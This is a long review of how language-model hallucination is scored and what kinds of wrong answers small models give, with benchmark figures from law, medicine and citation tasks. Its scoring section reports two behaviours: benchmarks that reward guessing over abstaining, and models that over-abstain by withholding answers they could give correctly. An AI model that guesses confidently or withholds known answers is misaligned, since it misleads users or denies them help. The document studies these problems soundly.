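The company's overall Intelligence Index now weights accuracy and the non-hallucination rate separately instead of using the net score. In version 5.0.1, accuracy counts for 10 percent of the index and the non-hallucination rate for 5 percent. The index still rewards abstention, because a model that abstained on every question would earn all 5 points for not hallucinating. A model that answered every question, with no partly correct answers, would have a hallucination rate of 100 percent and would need 50 percent accuracy to earn the same 5 points.

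### The price of a wrong answer

Accuracy scores wrong answers and abstentions alike as zero, so guessing can raise a model's score but never lower it. Suppose one model answers 8 of 100 questions correctly and abstains on the rest. A second model gets the same 8 right, guesses at the other 92, and gets 5 of those right. Its accuracy is higher, at 13 percent against 8, but it also gives 87 wrong answers. Kalai and colleagues examined ten popular benchmarks and found that nine gave no credit for "I don't know". They argue that tuning models to do well on such tests trains them to guess instead of abstaining.

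Their remedy is the one some school exams use, a penalty for wrong answers. The test states a confidence target t in the instructions. A right answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0 and a wrong answer loses t/(1 − t) points. If the model's answer has a probability q of being right, the expected score for giving it is

q − (1 − q) × t/(1 − t)

Answering is better than abstaining when this is above zero. Multiplying by (1 − t) gives

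q(1 − t) − (1 − q)t > 0

The left side expands to q − qt − t + qt. The two qt terms cancel, which leaves q − t > 0, so answering pays only when q is greater than t. At t = 0 there is no penalty and the score is plain accuracy. At t = 0.5 the penalty is 1 point, and at 0.9 it is 9. (For t = 0.75 the paper lists a penalty of 2, but its formula gives 3. A penalty of 2 goes with a target of two thirds.)

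The Omniscience Index takes off 1 point for a wrong answer, so it corresponds to t = 0.5. To maximise its index, a model should answer only when it is more likely to be right than wrong. A model that did this well would get fewer than half of its answers wrong. Although MiniCPM5-2B often abstained, about 69 percent of the answers it gave were wrong, so by this standard it should have abstained more. However, the prompt told it only that abstaining is better than a wrong answer, not how much better.

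Other penalties lead to other rankings. This table rescores the September results per 100 questions, using the approximate counts of wrong answers:

| Penalty for a wrong answer | Target t | MiniCPM5-2B | Qwen3.5 9B | A model that always abstains |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 8 | 16 | 0 |
| 0.25 | 0.2 | 3 | −1 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.5 | −12 | −53 | 0 |
| 3 | 0.75 | −52 | −191 | 0 |

Each of the three ranks first at some penalty. Qwen gives 8 more right answers than MiniCPM5-2B and about 49 more wrong ones, so it is the better choice only if the penalty for a wrong answer is less than about a sixth of the value of a right one. That might be true for someone who treats the answers as leads and checks every one, but it is hard to imagine for someone who acts on them directly. Once the penalty passes 0.4, neither model is worth consulting on these questions.

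Kalai and colleagues propose stating the target before the model answers, so that it can adjust, which rescoring old answers doesn't allow. A test could then ask the same questions at several targets and check that, as the target rises, the model answers fewer of them and gets a larger share of its answers right. They call this behavioural calibration. They also argue that without a stated target, no single model will be best in general unless it is always right, because the ranking depends on a penalty the models weren't given.

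They acknowledge that the penalties are somewhat arbitrary. An ideal penalty would reflect the harm a wrong answer does, which varies with the user and the task. The rule also assumes that a model can estimate q. A model that is 90 percent confident in everything it says will answer every question at t = 0.75.

### Withheld answers

Penalties discourage guessing, but a model can also decline questions it would have answered correctly. None of the five measures detects this over-abstention directly, because they use only the model's actual responses. Measuring it requires running the same questions again with a prompt that demands an answer. The over-abstention rate is the share of questions answered correctly in the second run that the model declined in the first, when it was allowed to.

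The two hypothetical models in this table would be very different to use:

| Per 100 questions | Model X | Model Y |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers when forced to answer | 8 | 20 |
| Right answers when free to abstain | 8 | 8 |
| Wrong answers when free to abstain | 20 | 20 |
| Abstentions | 72 | 72 |
| Right answers withheld | 0 | 12 |
| Over-abstention rate | 0% | 60% |

X and Y both have an accuracy of 8 percent, an attempt rate of 28 percent, a hallucination rate of 22 percent and an index of −12. The published figures for MiniCPM5-2B are almost exactly the same, so it could be like X, like Y or anywhere in between. It needs more knowledge if it is like X, but if it is like Y, its developers could more than double its accuracy by changing when it refuses.

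Abstention can also be scored by precision and recall, as in Stanford AIMS Lab's *AbstentionBench*, which covers 20 datasets of questions that are unanswerable or omit necessary information. Precision is the share of a model's abstentions that were justified, and recall is the share of questions calling for abstention on which the model abstained. The lab's averages for 23 models range from 0.49 to 0.81.

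For questions that do have answers, one could call an abstention justified if the model's forced answer was wrong. Model Y would have got 80 questions wrong and abstains on 60 of them, so its recall is 75 percent. It abstains 72 times in total, so its precision is 83 percent. Both figures look good even though the other 12 abstentions withhold three fifths of the right answers the model could give. When a model would get most questions wrong, most of its abstentions are justified even if it picks them at random.

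A model forced to answer can guess correctly without knowing the answer, and a model that declined to guess was arguably right to. These lucky guesses are most likely to inflate the forced score on questions with few possible answers, such as those asking for a year within a decade. Asking each question several times would help to separate correct answers the model gives consistently from those it gives only once.

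Hard tests also make it difficult to see the harm of abstaining too often. If MiniCPM5-2B had refused every question on AA-Omniscience, it would have lost 8 right answers per 100 questions, avoided about 20 wrong ones and raised its index by 12 points. Refusing everything would do more harm on easier questions. The 4-billion-parameter Gemma 3 base model got 65.8 percent of TriviaQA right, so it would give up about 66 right answers per 100 questions to avoid at most 34 wrong ones. Anyone choosing a small model for everyday questions would want to know its attempt rate on an easy set as well as its hallucination rate on a hard one.

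### Sampling error

All these rates depend on which questions happened to be in the test. For a rate r measured on n questions, the standard error is √(r(1 − r)/n). An accuracy of 8 percent on 600 questions has a standard error of 1.1 percentage points, so the 95 percent interval is about plus or minus 2 points, or roughly 6 to 10 percent. With 6,000 questions, the interval narrows to plus or minus 0.7 points.

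The sample size for the error rate among attempts is the number of questions the model attempts. A model that attempts 29 percent of 600 questions gives 174 answers, so an error rate of 69 percent is uncertain by about 7 points either way. If a model attempted only 2 percent, the rate would depend on 12 answers and would be nearly worthless. The models with the lowest hallucination rates can be the ones whose answers are hardest to assess.

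The index needs a different formula, since each question contributes +1, 0 or −1. With c, i and N as before, its standard error is

100 × √(((c + i)/N − ((c − i)/N)²) / N)

The standard error for the MiniCPM5-2B results is 0.7 points on 6,000 questions and would be 2.1 points on 600. The 95 percent interval is about −13 to −11 on the full set and would be about −16 to −8 on 600 questions. The 41-point gap between this model and Qwen3.5 9B is far too large to be due to sampling error at either size.

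Repeating a test with the same questions doesn't measure this kind of error. In the repeat runs by Jackson and colleagues, the index had a standard deviation below 0.005, which is half a point if they measured it on a scale from −1 to 1. That spread reflects randomness in generating and grading replies, and doesn't measure how much the score would change with different questions of the same kind.

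Close comparisons between two models that answered the same questions need a paired test. Suppose that out of 600 questions, model A gets 48 right (8 percent) and model B gets 66 right (11 percent). Treating the results as two separate samples gives a difference of 3 points with a standard error of 1.7, which isn't significant at the usual 5 percent level. But if both models were right on the same 40 questions, then A alone was right on 8 and B alone on 26. The questions that both got right or both got wrong don't show which model is better, so the paired test uses only the other 34.

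If the models were equally good, each of those 34 questions would be as likely to favour A as B, like a coin toss. A split at least as uneven as 8 to 26 has a probability of about 0.3 percent, which is good evidence that B is better. This is the exact form of McNemar's test. For larger numbers, with b and d as the two counts of questions that only one model got right, a quick approximation is

z = (b − d) / √(b + d)

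where a value beyond 1.96 in either direction is significant at 5 percent. Here it is 18/√34, or 3.1. The advantage of pairing depends on the overlap. If the two models' right answers had coincided only as often as chance predicts, about 5 times, then z would have been 1.8, the same as without pairing. Small models probably overlap a good deal, since they tend to know the same famous facts.

For the index, one can subtract A's score from B's on each question and test whether the average difference is zero. The hallucination rate is harder to compare because each model has its own denominator, the number of questions it failed to answer correctly. Bootstrapping can handle this. A program draws 600 questions at random from the 600, allowing repeats, then computes both models' rates on the draw and records the difference. After several thousand draws, the middle 95 percent of the differences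 gives a 95 percent confidence interval for the difference between the models' rates.

When Artificial Analysis launched version 1.1, it compared the net scores of 86 models on the public and private questions and found a correlation of 0.991, with an average difference of 0.2 points. The public questions can therefore distinguish a model at −50 from one at +20. They may not reliably rank two small models at −12 and −9, because a correlation computed over such a wide range of scores can be nearly perfect even when neighbouring models swap places.

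## Recurring kinds of wrong answer to short factual questions

A hallucination rate counts one error whether a model gives a neighboring town as someone's birthplace or describes an animal that never existed. These are different problems, because more training text might supply the right birthplace, but the only good answer about the animal is that it never existed. Some kinds of error also become rarer in larger models, while others barely change.

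### A wrong item of the right type

The most common error is to name the wrong person, place, date or number. *HalluTruthQA-4K* (Bekhouche, Bouchekif and colleagues, 2026) tested Fanar-1-9B-Instruct, an open model with 9 billion parameters built mainly for Arabic, on 4,000 Arabic questions written by experts on Islamic knowledge, history, science and geography. One question asks which Companion the Prophet Muhammad prayed for with the words "O God, give him understanding of the religion". The model answered Mu'adh ibn Jabal, but the reference answer is Abdullah ibn Abbas. Both men were Companions, so a reader who doesn't know the answer has no reason to doubt the model's.

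The experts found at least one error in 44.7 percent of the replies. They marked the wrong words in each and sorted the 2,419 marked passages by type. Of these, 58.9 percent contradicted a known fact, usually by giving a wrong name, date, number or place. That share was 92.6 percent in science and 59.1 percent in geography, where the model invented more. When reviewers checked the labels, they agreed with the experts more closely on whether a reply contained an error (kappa 0.92) than on its detailed type (0.80), so the breakdown by type is less certain than the overall error rate.

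*FactNet* (2026) breaks down wrong closed-book answers in more detail. The models confused related entities with similar names in 34 percent of them, gave the wrong date (such as a date of death instead of birth) in 28 percent, and gave a wrong number in the right unit in 24 percent. The models tested include GPT-4o, so the proportions may differ for small models.

### A famous item in place of an obscure one

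Sometimes a model gives a wrong answer that is better known than the right one. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *The Law of Knowledge Overshadowing*, give the example of a model that was asked for a famous singer in North Korea and named Kim Jong Un, the country's leader. This can happen even when the right answer is among the options given. In *Large Language Models Systematically Favor Popular Options* (2026), DeepSeek-V2-Lite answered a multiple-choice question with Marguerite of Valois instead of the correct option, the less famous Marie de' Medici.

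Ni, Bi and colleagues (2025), in *Popular but Wrong*, measured how often this happens. They asked models who directed a film, who performed a song and where a basketball player was born. They measured fame by counting the language editions of Wikipedia that had a page about the person or city. The table shows the results for three sizes of Qwen2.5, in percent.

| Question type | Measure | 7B | 14B | 32B |
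|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film directors | Accuracy | 21.0 | 46.9 | 43.7 |
| | Wrong answers more famous than the reference | 56.1 | 47.8 | 55.1 |
| Song performers | Accuracy | 11.7 | 24.7 | 18.5 |
| | Wrong answers more famous than the reference | 59.6 | 43.7 | 51.6 |
| Players' birthplaces | Accuracy | 4.2 | 7.4 | 7.8 |
| | Wrong answers more famous than the reference | 73.1 | 78.8 | 79.4 |

The birthplace results are good evidence for Ni and colleagues' conclusion that wrong answers tend to be more popular than right ones, but the film and song results aren't. Close to half of the wrong answers about films and songs were more famous than the right ones, as would be expected if the two were about equally famous. The wrong directors that ChatGPT named were mostly obscure, with pages in a median of 5 languages, against 21 for the right directors. Its wrong birthplaces had pages in a median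 of 186 languages, against 75 for the right ones, and its 8,667 wrong birthplace answers included only about 1,150 different places. A model that has little information about a player can answer with a big city, but there may be no equally obvious default for the director of a film.

### Things that do not exist

Any specific answer to a question about an invented thing is false. Bang and colleagues included two sets of such questions in HalluLens. For the first, they mixed words from real names of animals, plants, bacteria and medicines, checked that the new names were not in the databases the real ones came from, and wrote 8,000 questions. For the second, language models made up 1,950 businesses, events and products, and a web search confirmed that none of the names was in use. A model passes if it says the thing doesn't exist or declines to describe it.

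Claude, a commercial model, described the mixed name *Koponeniella brandegeei* as a flowering plant native to Mexico, then added that this was all it could confidently provide. Among the small models, Mistral 7B treated 94.7 percent of the mixed names as real, and Llama 3.1 8B treated 19.8 percent as real. Both rates were lower for made-up businesses, events and products, at 78.0 percent for Mistral and 6.6 percent for Llama.

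A low rate of answering questions about invented names doesn't prove that a model can tell them from real ones. Llama 3.1 8B also declined 83.1 percent of the HalluLens questions that do have answers, so general caution may explain much of its good result. The Gemma models declined to discuss any medicine, real or invented. Pairing each invented name with an equally obscure real one would show whether a model recognizes the invented names or declines unfamiliar ones in general.

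*Lost in Diffusion* (2026) reuses these tasks for diffusion language models, which refine many tokens at once instead of writing from left to right. It grades replies with Gemini-2.5-Flash instead of the original Llama models, so small differences between its rates and the original rates may come from the change of grader.

### False premises

A question can also assume something false about real things. A made-up example is "When did Toronto become the capital of Canada?" A model that answers "1867" has accepted the premise, while a good reply would say that the capital is Ottawa.

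In *Confidently Wrong, Silently So*, Pandey, Pandey and Raghu (2026) asked four models with about 3 to 4 billion parameters 110 questions with false premises, some of them about nonexistent things. They counted a reply as a failure if the model gave a substantive answer and rated its own confidence at 80 or more out of 100. Apple's closed model for app developers failed on 69.1 percent of the questions. Among the open models, Gemma-3-4B failed on 26.4 percent, Llama-3.2-3B on 12.7 percent and Ministral-3B on 7.3 percent.

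Apple's model challenged the premise or declined on the other 30.9 percent, so an inability to decline doesn't explain why it accepted the rest. It declined only 0.7 percent of 150 answerable questions. The figures for the open models are harder to interpret. A made-up answer given with a confidence rating of 70 would not count as a failure, so Ministral may have accepted more than 7.3 percent of the premises. Pandey and colleagues also ran Apple's model on a laptop and the others through a hosted service, which may explain some of the difference.

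Questions that people really ask may be harder, because the false assumption is less obvious. *Two Axes of LLM Abstention* (2026) uses 1,000 questions from a Reddit forum where people ask for simple explanations, and half of the questions have a false premise. The models answered both halves equally fluently. When asked directly whether the premise was sound, Qwen2.5-7B gave an average score of 0.93 to the sound questions and 0.84 to the false-premise questions, so it endorsed most of the false premises.

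### Misconceptions and outdated facts

A model can also learn common misconceptions from its training text. Cheng and colleagues recorded one such answer, that the Earth is closest to the Sun "during the summer". In 2021, Lin, Hilton and Evans introduced TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite such mistakes, and found that larger models were generally less truthful than smaller ones. A larger model is better at reproducing its training text, including its common errors.

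That finding is now mainly of historical interest. Bang and colleagues consider TruthfulQA saturated because its questions have entered training data, and they also found that some of its reference answers are wrong. A recent model may therefore score well because it has learned the test. Wu and colleagues include 471 TruthfulQA questions in the knowledge-error part of *PRISM*, where they make up about a quarter of the items. On that part, the 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 3 did slightly better than the 8-billion version, with a hallucination rate (100 minus the model's score) of 20.7 percent compared with 23.2 percent. This is only indirect evidence about misconceptions, because the result also covers several other kinds of question.

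Some wrong answers are outdated ones that used to be correct, such as Tokyo for the latest Summer Olympics host. None of these studies reports how often small models give them. Wu and colleagues put incorrect and outdated knowledge in one category, and Bang and colleagues exclude outdated answers from their definition of hallucination. Researchers could count outdated answers by listing the formerly correct answers to each question, such as previous hosts or office-holders, and checking how many wrong answers are on the list.

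### False details around an answer

A reply can answer the question correctly and still contain a falsehood. Bekhouche and colleagues asked which sura of the Quran has two places where the reader should prostrate. The model correctly answered Surat al-Hajj, but gave the second place as verse 29 instead of verse 77. They also asked which verses mention shipbuilding and which prophet practised it. The model answered Moses instead of Noah and cited several wrong verses in support.

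The experts counted both replies as hallucinations, so their figure of 44.7 percent is not the share of questions the model got wrong. Unsupported claims, wrong citations and similar problems with evidence made up 27.4 percent of the marked passages, and inventions another 11.1 percent. More than a fifth of the faulty replies contained at least two errors.

Longer replies gave the model more chances to go wrong. The experts found an error in 20.2 percent of replies of up to five words and 59.3 percent of those with 16 to 30 words. Beyond that, length made little difference, and 56.1 percent of replies with more than 60 words contained an error. Some of the increase may be due to harder questions needing longer answers. Still, asking for only the answer probably prevents some of these errors, though it also hides how little information the model has about the subject.

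### Replies that are not answers

Very small models sometimes fail to produce an answer. They repeat the prompt, list every option or drift off the subject. Subramanian and colleagues tested six existing models of 1 to 1.5 billion parameters, and three scored zero on at least one question set for such reasons. However, the test supplied passages, which gave the models more text to repeat than a closed-book question would. The problem was much rarer at 9 billion parameters, where irrelevant or unintelligible text made up only 1.5 percent of the passages that Bekhouche and colleagues marked.

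Failures of this kind can also make a small model seem to lack knowledge it has. Sun, Li and colleagues (2025) built *OnionEval*, a test for models with fewer than 10 billion parameters, with 3,356 questions about 515 things in 19 categories. They took simple facts from Google's Knowledge Graph, had GPT-4 write false versions, and had people remove the unclear ones. For instance, "Segway was invented by Dean Kamen" became "Segway was invented by aliens".

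The models judged these statements instead of answering open questions. In the simplest version, the prompt gives a statement such as "Tulip flowers are generally black" and asks for "yes" if it is wrong. In the next, a man called Mike reads this in a book, disagrees and thinks tulips are generally purple, and the model has to say whether Mike is right. The last version is the same but adds a description of the café where he is reading. A reply that is neither "yes" nor "no" counts as an error. These are some of the accuracies, in percent:

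| Model | Statement alone | With Mike | With Mike and the café |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 90.7 | 0.9 | 2.6 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 98.5 | 0.2 | 0.5 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 91.5 | 89.1 | 89.8 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 94.3 | 35.5 | 33.9 |
| Gemma 2 27B | 94.1 | 80.7 | 75.8 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 50.5 | 1.9 | 2.4 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 98.3 | 79.1 | 84.6 |

Sun and colleagues conclude that small models have learned the facts but struggle to reason about them in context. However, a model that guessed between "yes" and "no" would get about half the answers right, so a score near zero needs another explanation. If Mike is right in every item, as he is in the published example, a model that always answers "no" will score zero. The prompt also includes instructions to think step by step but to reply only with "yes" or "no", and the software cut replies off after 32 tokens, so a model that began by writing out its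 reasoning would have run out of space.

Other results in the paper suggest that the format was at fault. Prompting for step-by-step reasoning raised the scores on the first Mike version to 74.9 percent for the 3-billion-parameter model and 69.5 percent for the 8-billion one. When given the relevant facts, the models scored 5.4 and 7.0 percent. It is unclear how much step-by-step reasoning improved the smaller model's score, because the paper gives the original score as 0.9 percent in the table and 23.9 percent in the text.

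Sun and colleagues also propose a "context influence" score. With accuracy A₀ on the bare statement and A₁ and A₂ on the two longer versions, it is

CI = (1 − A₀) + ((A₀ − A₁) + (A₀ − A₂)) / 2

The A₀ terms cancel, which leaves

CI = 1 − (A₁ + A₂) / 2

The score is therefore just the average error rate on the two longer versions. A model that did equally badly on all three would get a high score even though the context had no influence on it.

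### What changes with size

HalluLens allows comparisons within model families. Besides the invented names, it has 5,000 short questions, such as who played flute on "Living in the Material World". A language model writes new ones from Wikipedia for each test. Bang and colleagues spread the questions evenly over ten levels of difficulty, using each page's position in Wikipedia's network of links to estimate how well known its subject is. In a sample they checked, 97.2 percent of the generated reference answers were correct. The table gives percentages, and the last two columns show how often each model treated an invented thing as real.

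| Model | Wikipedia questions declined | Error rate among attempts | Mixed species and medicine names | Made-up businesses, events and products |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 83.1 | 48.4 | 19.8 | 6.6 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 52.0 | 37.3 | 40.7 | 7.3 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 56.8 | 26.8 | 11.5 | 2.3 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 22.9 | 76.0 | 58.7 | 21.5 |
| Gemma 2 27B | 19.2 | 68.3 | 61.0 | 20.9 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 13.9 | 85.2 | 64.5 | 34.2 |
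| Qwen2.5 14B | 15.9 | 78.1 | 48.1 | 11.2 |
| Mistral 7B | 7.8 | 81.2 | 94.7 | 78.0 |
| Mistral Nemo 12B | 1.1 | 75.5 | 90.9 | 76.1 |

The error rate among attempted questions falls slowly with model size in all four families. Doubling Qwen's size reduced it by only 7 points. A larger model can have a lower error rate and still give more false answers in total if it attempts more questions. Llama 3.1 8B answered about 8 percent of all the questions wrongly, while the 70-billion-parameter version answered about 18 percent wrongly because it attempted far more of them.

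Model size has no consistent effect on how often models accept invented names. As size increased, the rate fell clearly for Qwen, barely changed for Gemma and Mistral, and doubled before falling for Llama. Training seems to matter more. Llama 3.3 70B accepted 66.9 percent of the mixed names, while Llama 3.1 70B, which is the same size, accepted 40.7 percent.

On *PRISM*'s missing-knowledge questions, the hallucination rate fell from 18.4 percent for Llama 3 8B to 7.4 percent for the 70-billion version, a much larger drop than on knowledge errors. But only 410 of those 2,078 questions are about fictional things. Others cover science, medicine, recent events and private information, and some items supply context. The improvement could therefore come mostly from real subjects that the larger model knows more about, in which case it wouldn't contradict the HalluLens results.

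Model size may also help less when the invented thing is plausible. *Refusing the Impossible* (2026) tests requests for code, so it is only a parallel to factual questions. Models with up to 7 billion parameters went along with 84 percent of requests for something theoretically impossible, compared with 32 percent for the largest group. When the request named a plausible but nonexistent software package for JavaScript or Rust, the small models failed every time and the largest failed 85 percent of the time. A larger model's ability to work out that a task is impossible doesn't help it tell from a plausible name that a package doesn't exist.

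There is conflicting evidence on famous substitutes. Zhang and colleagues trained models with 160 million to 13 billion parameters on artificial statements in which one completion was much more common than another. They measured

R = HR / RR

where HR is how often a model gives the common completion when the rare one is correct, and RR is how often it gives the common completion when that is correct. R rose in a straight line with the logarithm of model size, so larger models were more prone to let a common fact override a rare one. But the statements consisted of randomly chosen tokens, and every model saw the same limited data. In ordinary training, a larger model also learns more rare facts. The Qwen2.5 results show no steady rise for films or songs and only a small one for birthplaces. Larger models gave fewer wrong answers about films, but the share of those errors that were famous substitutes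 hardly changed.

*Two Axes of LLM Abstention* has the best evidence on how size affects the handling of false premises within a model family. It measures how well a model's answer about the premise separates sound questions from flawed ones, on a scale where 0.5 is chance. Qwen2.5 scored 0.43 with 3 billion parameters, 0.64 with 7 billion and 0.67 with 14 billion. Gemma 2 scored 0.66 with 2 billion, so this ability doesn't depend on size alone. The evidence is too thin to say how size affects false details around a right answer or outdated answers, since Bekhouche and colleagues tested a single model and there are no separate counts of outdated answers.

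### Which errors each scoring method catches

The comparison method affects which of these errors appear in the results. If the reference for the question about prostration is "Surat al-Hajj, verses 18 and 77", token F1 is as lenient on the model's wrong verse as it was on "28.0" in the coke question, while exact match rejects the reply. If the reference is only "Surat al-Hajj", a containment check accepts the reply, and a model grader probably would too, unless it had learned the verse numbers.

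| Kind of error | Word matching | Embedding similarity | Model grader with a reference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong or more famous item | Exact match catches it; token F1 can miss it in a long answer | Often misses it | Usually catches it |
| Invented thing or false premise | Needs a list of refusal phrases | Unreliable | Catches it if told what is false |
| Misconception | Token F1 can miss it if the wording is close to the truth | Often misses it | Catches it if the reference is right |
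| Outdated fact | Catches it only if the reference is current | Often misses it | Catches it only if the reference is current |
| False detail around a right answer | Containment misses it | Often misses it | Can miss it if the reference lacks the detail |
| Repetition or prompt echo | Containment can accept it | Unreliable | Usually rejects it, but may label it an abstention |

Word matching is hard to apply to questions about invented things or false premises because there is no correct name or number to look for. Pandey and colleagues used a fixed list of phrases that signal a refusal or a challenge to the premise. This takes little compute and produces the same result every time, but it can miss a correction that is worded unexpectedly. A model grader handles varied wording better. The grader in HalluLens matched human judgments on 94.8 percent of the replies about invented things.

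Checking each claim in a response separately would catch a wrong verse number. A test that asks only for the answer takes less work, but it can't measure false details in explanations, so its error rate will be lower than the rate people see when they let the same model explain its answers.

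## Wrong and empty answers in specialist fields

People who ask specialist questions often need one particular detail, such as a dose, a section number or the next step in a repair. That detail may appear only a few times in a small model's training data, or not at all. The model can then invent one, or give an answer so general that it would suit almost any question in the field. Multiple-choice tests hide both failures because the model only has to pick an option.

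### What makes these questions harder

Specialist facts appear less often in ordinary text than general facts do, and nearly correct answers are less acceptable. In a US legal citation such as "231 Ariz. 145", the numbers give the volume and page in a printed series of court decisions. If that is the correct citation, *LegalCiteBench* (Chen, Yin and Zhou, 2026) counts "231 Ariz. 150" as wrong because it gives a different page. Answers in specialist fields also tend to be longer, because the user may need the reasons and exceptions as well as the conclusion.

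Reference answers are also harder to produce in specialist fields, since few people can write or check them. Exams come with official answers, but those can be faulty. Nananukul and Kejriwal (2026), in *From Small to Large*, gave 3,076 medical exam questions to twelve models, and all twelve were marked wrong on the same 107. Claude Opus 5.5 audited the answer keys for those 107 questions and judged 65 to be wrong, outdated or ambiguous. Chen and Yin's team avoided writing references by using the cases that courts had cited in their opinions, but a model then gets no credit for naming a different case that would have served just as well.

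### The generic answer

Legal questions leave a lot of room for generic answers. In an example from *GRACE* (Xu, Huo and colleagues, 2026), a foreign state buys a house in Ottawa for its diplomats, and a citizens' group objects that a Canadian act bars non-Canadians from buying homes. A reply that foreign buyers face restrictions and that the outcome depends on the circumstances would be true but useless, because section 4(4) of the act expressly allows foreign states to buy homes for diplomatic purposes.

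In technical support, an omission can do damage. *Evaluating LLMs' Effectiveness on Real-World Consumer Device Repair Questions* (2026) reports that models often gave overly generic computer troubleshooting steps that left out the critical next action. They also recommended risky recovery steps before telling the user to secure the data. Each step may be reasonable for some computer, but someone with a failing drive needs to know which to take first.

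Studies of specialist questions rarely count generic answers separately, so there is no good estimate of how common they are. Nananukul and Kejriwal's grader, for example, labels each free-form answer only as correct or incorrect. Labelling whether an answer contradicts or omits each key fact would separate false answers from vague ones.

Another way to detect a generic answer is to check whether it fits other questions equally well. Nananukul and Kejriwal ran a related check on their grader, comparing each model's answer with the reference for its own question and with the reference for a random question from the same exam. The average embedding similarity was 0.70 for answers graded correct, 0.28 for those graded incorrect, and 0.10 for the random pairings. Wrong answers were therefore usually closer to the reference for their own question than to a random one.

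### Specific answers with the wrong detail

These made-up replies illustrate some common ways for a specialist answer to go wrong:

| Failure | Question | Wrong reply | Correct information |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong dose | What is a typical daily dose of levothyroxine, a thyroid drug? | "100 milligrams" | Doctors prescribe it in micrograms, so this is about a thousand times too much |
| Wrong version | Which version of Python removed the distutils module? | "3.10" | Version 3.12 removed it; 3.10 only marked it as outdated |
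| Another country's rule | What is the minimum age for buying alcohol in Quebec? | "21" | It is 18; the US minimum is 21 |
| Misread abbreviation | What does MS mean in a note about a heart valve? | "Multiple sclerosis" | Mitral stenosis, a narrowed valve |
| False relation | Which drug reverses heparin, a blood thinner? | "Vitamin K" | Protamine does; vitamin K reverses warfarin, another blood thinner |

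Each reply has the right form and uses real terms from the field. Abbreviations are a particular problem in biomedicine. *Benchmarking large language models for biomedical natural language processing applications and recommendations* (Chen, Hu and colleagues, 2025) notes that "AP2" can refer to a gene, a chemical or a cell line.

Models can also describe features that a product lacks. In *Evaluating Hallucinations in Domain-Adapted Large Language Models*, Porwal and colleagues (2026) trained Llama-2-7B on documentation for Lamini, a software library for building language models. They then asked the model whether Lamini, which works mainly with text, could process audio and video. The model answered that Lamini could process both effectively, but according to the reference answer, video might require additional tools. The claim would be easy to believe because many AI products handle video.

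Nananukul and Kejriwal describe the typical wrong answer in medicine as a false premise followed confidently to its conclusion. In their example, two Qwen models answer the same question with explanations of similar length and form that differ only on the anatomical fact that decides the answer.

### Invented papers, cases and laws

Citations are easier to check than most claims. For instance, a DOI, the permanent identifier of a publication, can be looked up in public databases. In *ArxEval*, Sinha, Virk and colleagues (2025) tested 15 open models, nine of which had between 7 and 9 billion parameters. In each of 265 prompts, they shuffled together the words of two paper titles and asked for only the titles and DOIs of two related papers. A model that followed the instructions would have given 530 DOIs.

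Mistral 7B gave 425 DOIs, of which 109 existed. Qwen2.5 7B gave 172, of which 70 existed, and Gemma 2 9B gave one, which did not exist. Sinha and colleagues report that the average share of real DOIs was about 18 percent, although the counts in their table give about 23 percent. None of the real DOIs belonged to the paper the model had named, so readers have to check which paper a DOI leads to as well as whether it exists.

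The shuffled titles make this an odd request, and the researchers had compressed the models to 4 bits, so results might be better in ordinary use. In a second task in the same study, the models described papers from jumbled titles, and the researchers used embedding similarity to measure how close each description was to the paper's abstract. Mistral 7B scored highest, but it had also produced the most nonexistent DOIs, 316. The similarity score can be misleading because a fluent account of the general subject can score well even if the model has no information about the paper.

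Chen and colleagues tested 21 models on US case law. They wrote lawyer-style questions based on 1,000 court opinions and asked for the cases each opinion cited. They scored the answers from 0 to 100 with F1, counting matching citations instead of matching words. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored highest at 6.8, and a DeepSeek-R1 model with 1.5 billion parameters scored 0.06. When the prompt supplied some of the citations and asked for the rest, the same DeepSeek model scored 4.5 and OpenAI's o4-mini scored 4.1. The DeepSeek model is unlikely to store more case law than o4-mini, so differences this small may reflect mistakes by the grader, GPT-4o-mini.

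Among answers scoring 40 or less, the share that named at least one specific case or citation instead of abstaining was above 94 percent for 20 of the 21 models. Some of these may be real cases that the court had no reason to cite, so the figure does not measure how many citations were invented. The prompt also told the models to act as legal research experts and list the authorities directly. When a different prompt invited uncertainty, the models abstained in some cases where they had confidently fabricated before, but they did not get more citations right.

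*NitiBench+* (2026), a test on Thai law, measures invention more directly. It counts a citation as hallucinated only if the law does not exist or has no section with that number, and excludes citations that cannot be checked. Answering from memory, Qwen3-8B invented 19.2 percent of its checkable citations. A group of Thai models with 8 billion parameters ranged from 2.0 to 23.8 percent, while the 13 commercial models were at or near zero. Citations of real but irrelevant sections do not count as hallucinated, so the share of citations that would mislead a lawyer may be higher.

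Across all 33 models in that test, 82 percent of the 19,815 invented citations named a law that does not exist, and the rest cited a nonexistent section of a real law. Two Nemotron models produced most of the invented laws, so this split may not apply to other models. A reader can detect an invented law by searching for its name, but has to open a real law to discover that the cited section is missing.

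Supplying documents reduces hallucination but does not eliminate it. *Commit or Abstain?* (2026) cites earlier evaluations in which commercial legal research tools with retrieval hallucinated on 17 to 33 percent of queries, compared with at least 58 percent for general-purpose models. It also cites a study that found no consistent decline in citation hallucination across eight generations of ChatGPT models.

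### Medical exams with answer options

Most large medical tests are multiple-choice, because a program can mark them without an expert. *OpenMedEval* (Bi, Ma and colleagues, 2026), the largest comparison of open models, tested 172 models on 326,100 questions. All the questions had answer options, and 99.9 percent were in Chinese.

The two best models below 10 billion parameters, DeepSeek-R1-8B and OpenThinker-7B, averaged 69.5 and 63.5 percent accuracy on the exams. Both write out their reasoning before answering. Models with 1 to 3 billion parameters scored roughly 20 to 40 percent. Most questions were multiple choice with five options, where guessing gives 20 percent, so the weakest of these models may have known almost nothing that the exams tested.

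Bi and colleagues also had three language models sort the wrong answers by cause, and kept a label when at least two agreed. They attributed 38.2 percent to missing knowledge, 29.4 percent to faulty reasoning, 21.7 percent to hallucination and 10.7 percent to misread instructions. These are shares of the errors across models of all sizes, not of all answers. "Hallucination" here means a plausible but false medical claim in the model's reasoning, so a wrong option chosen because the model lacked a fact could be counted under missing knowledge instead. Two clinically trained researchers agreed with the labels in 87 of 100 cases, and the team calls the breakdown exploratory.

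### The same questions without options

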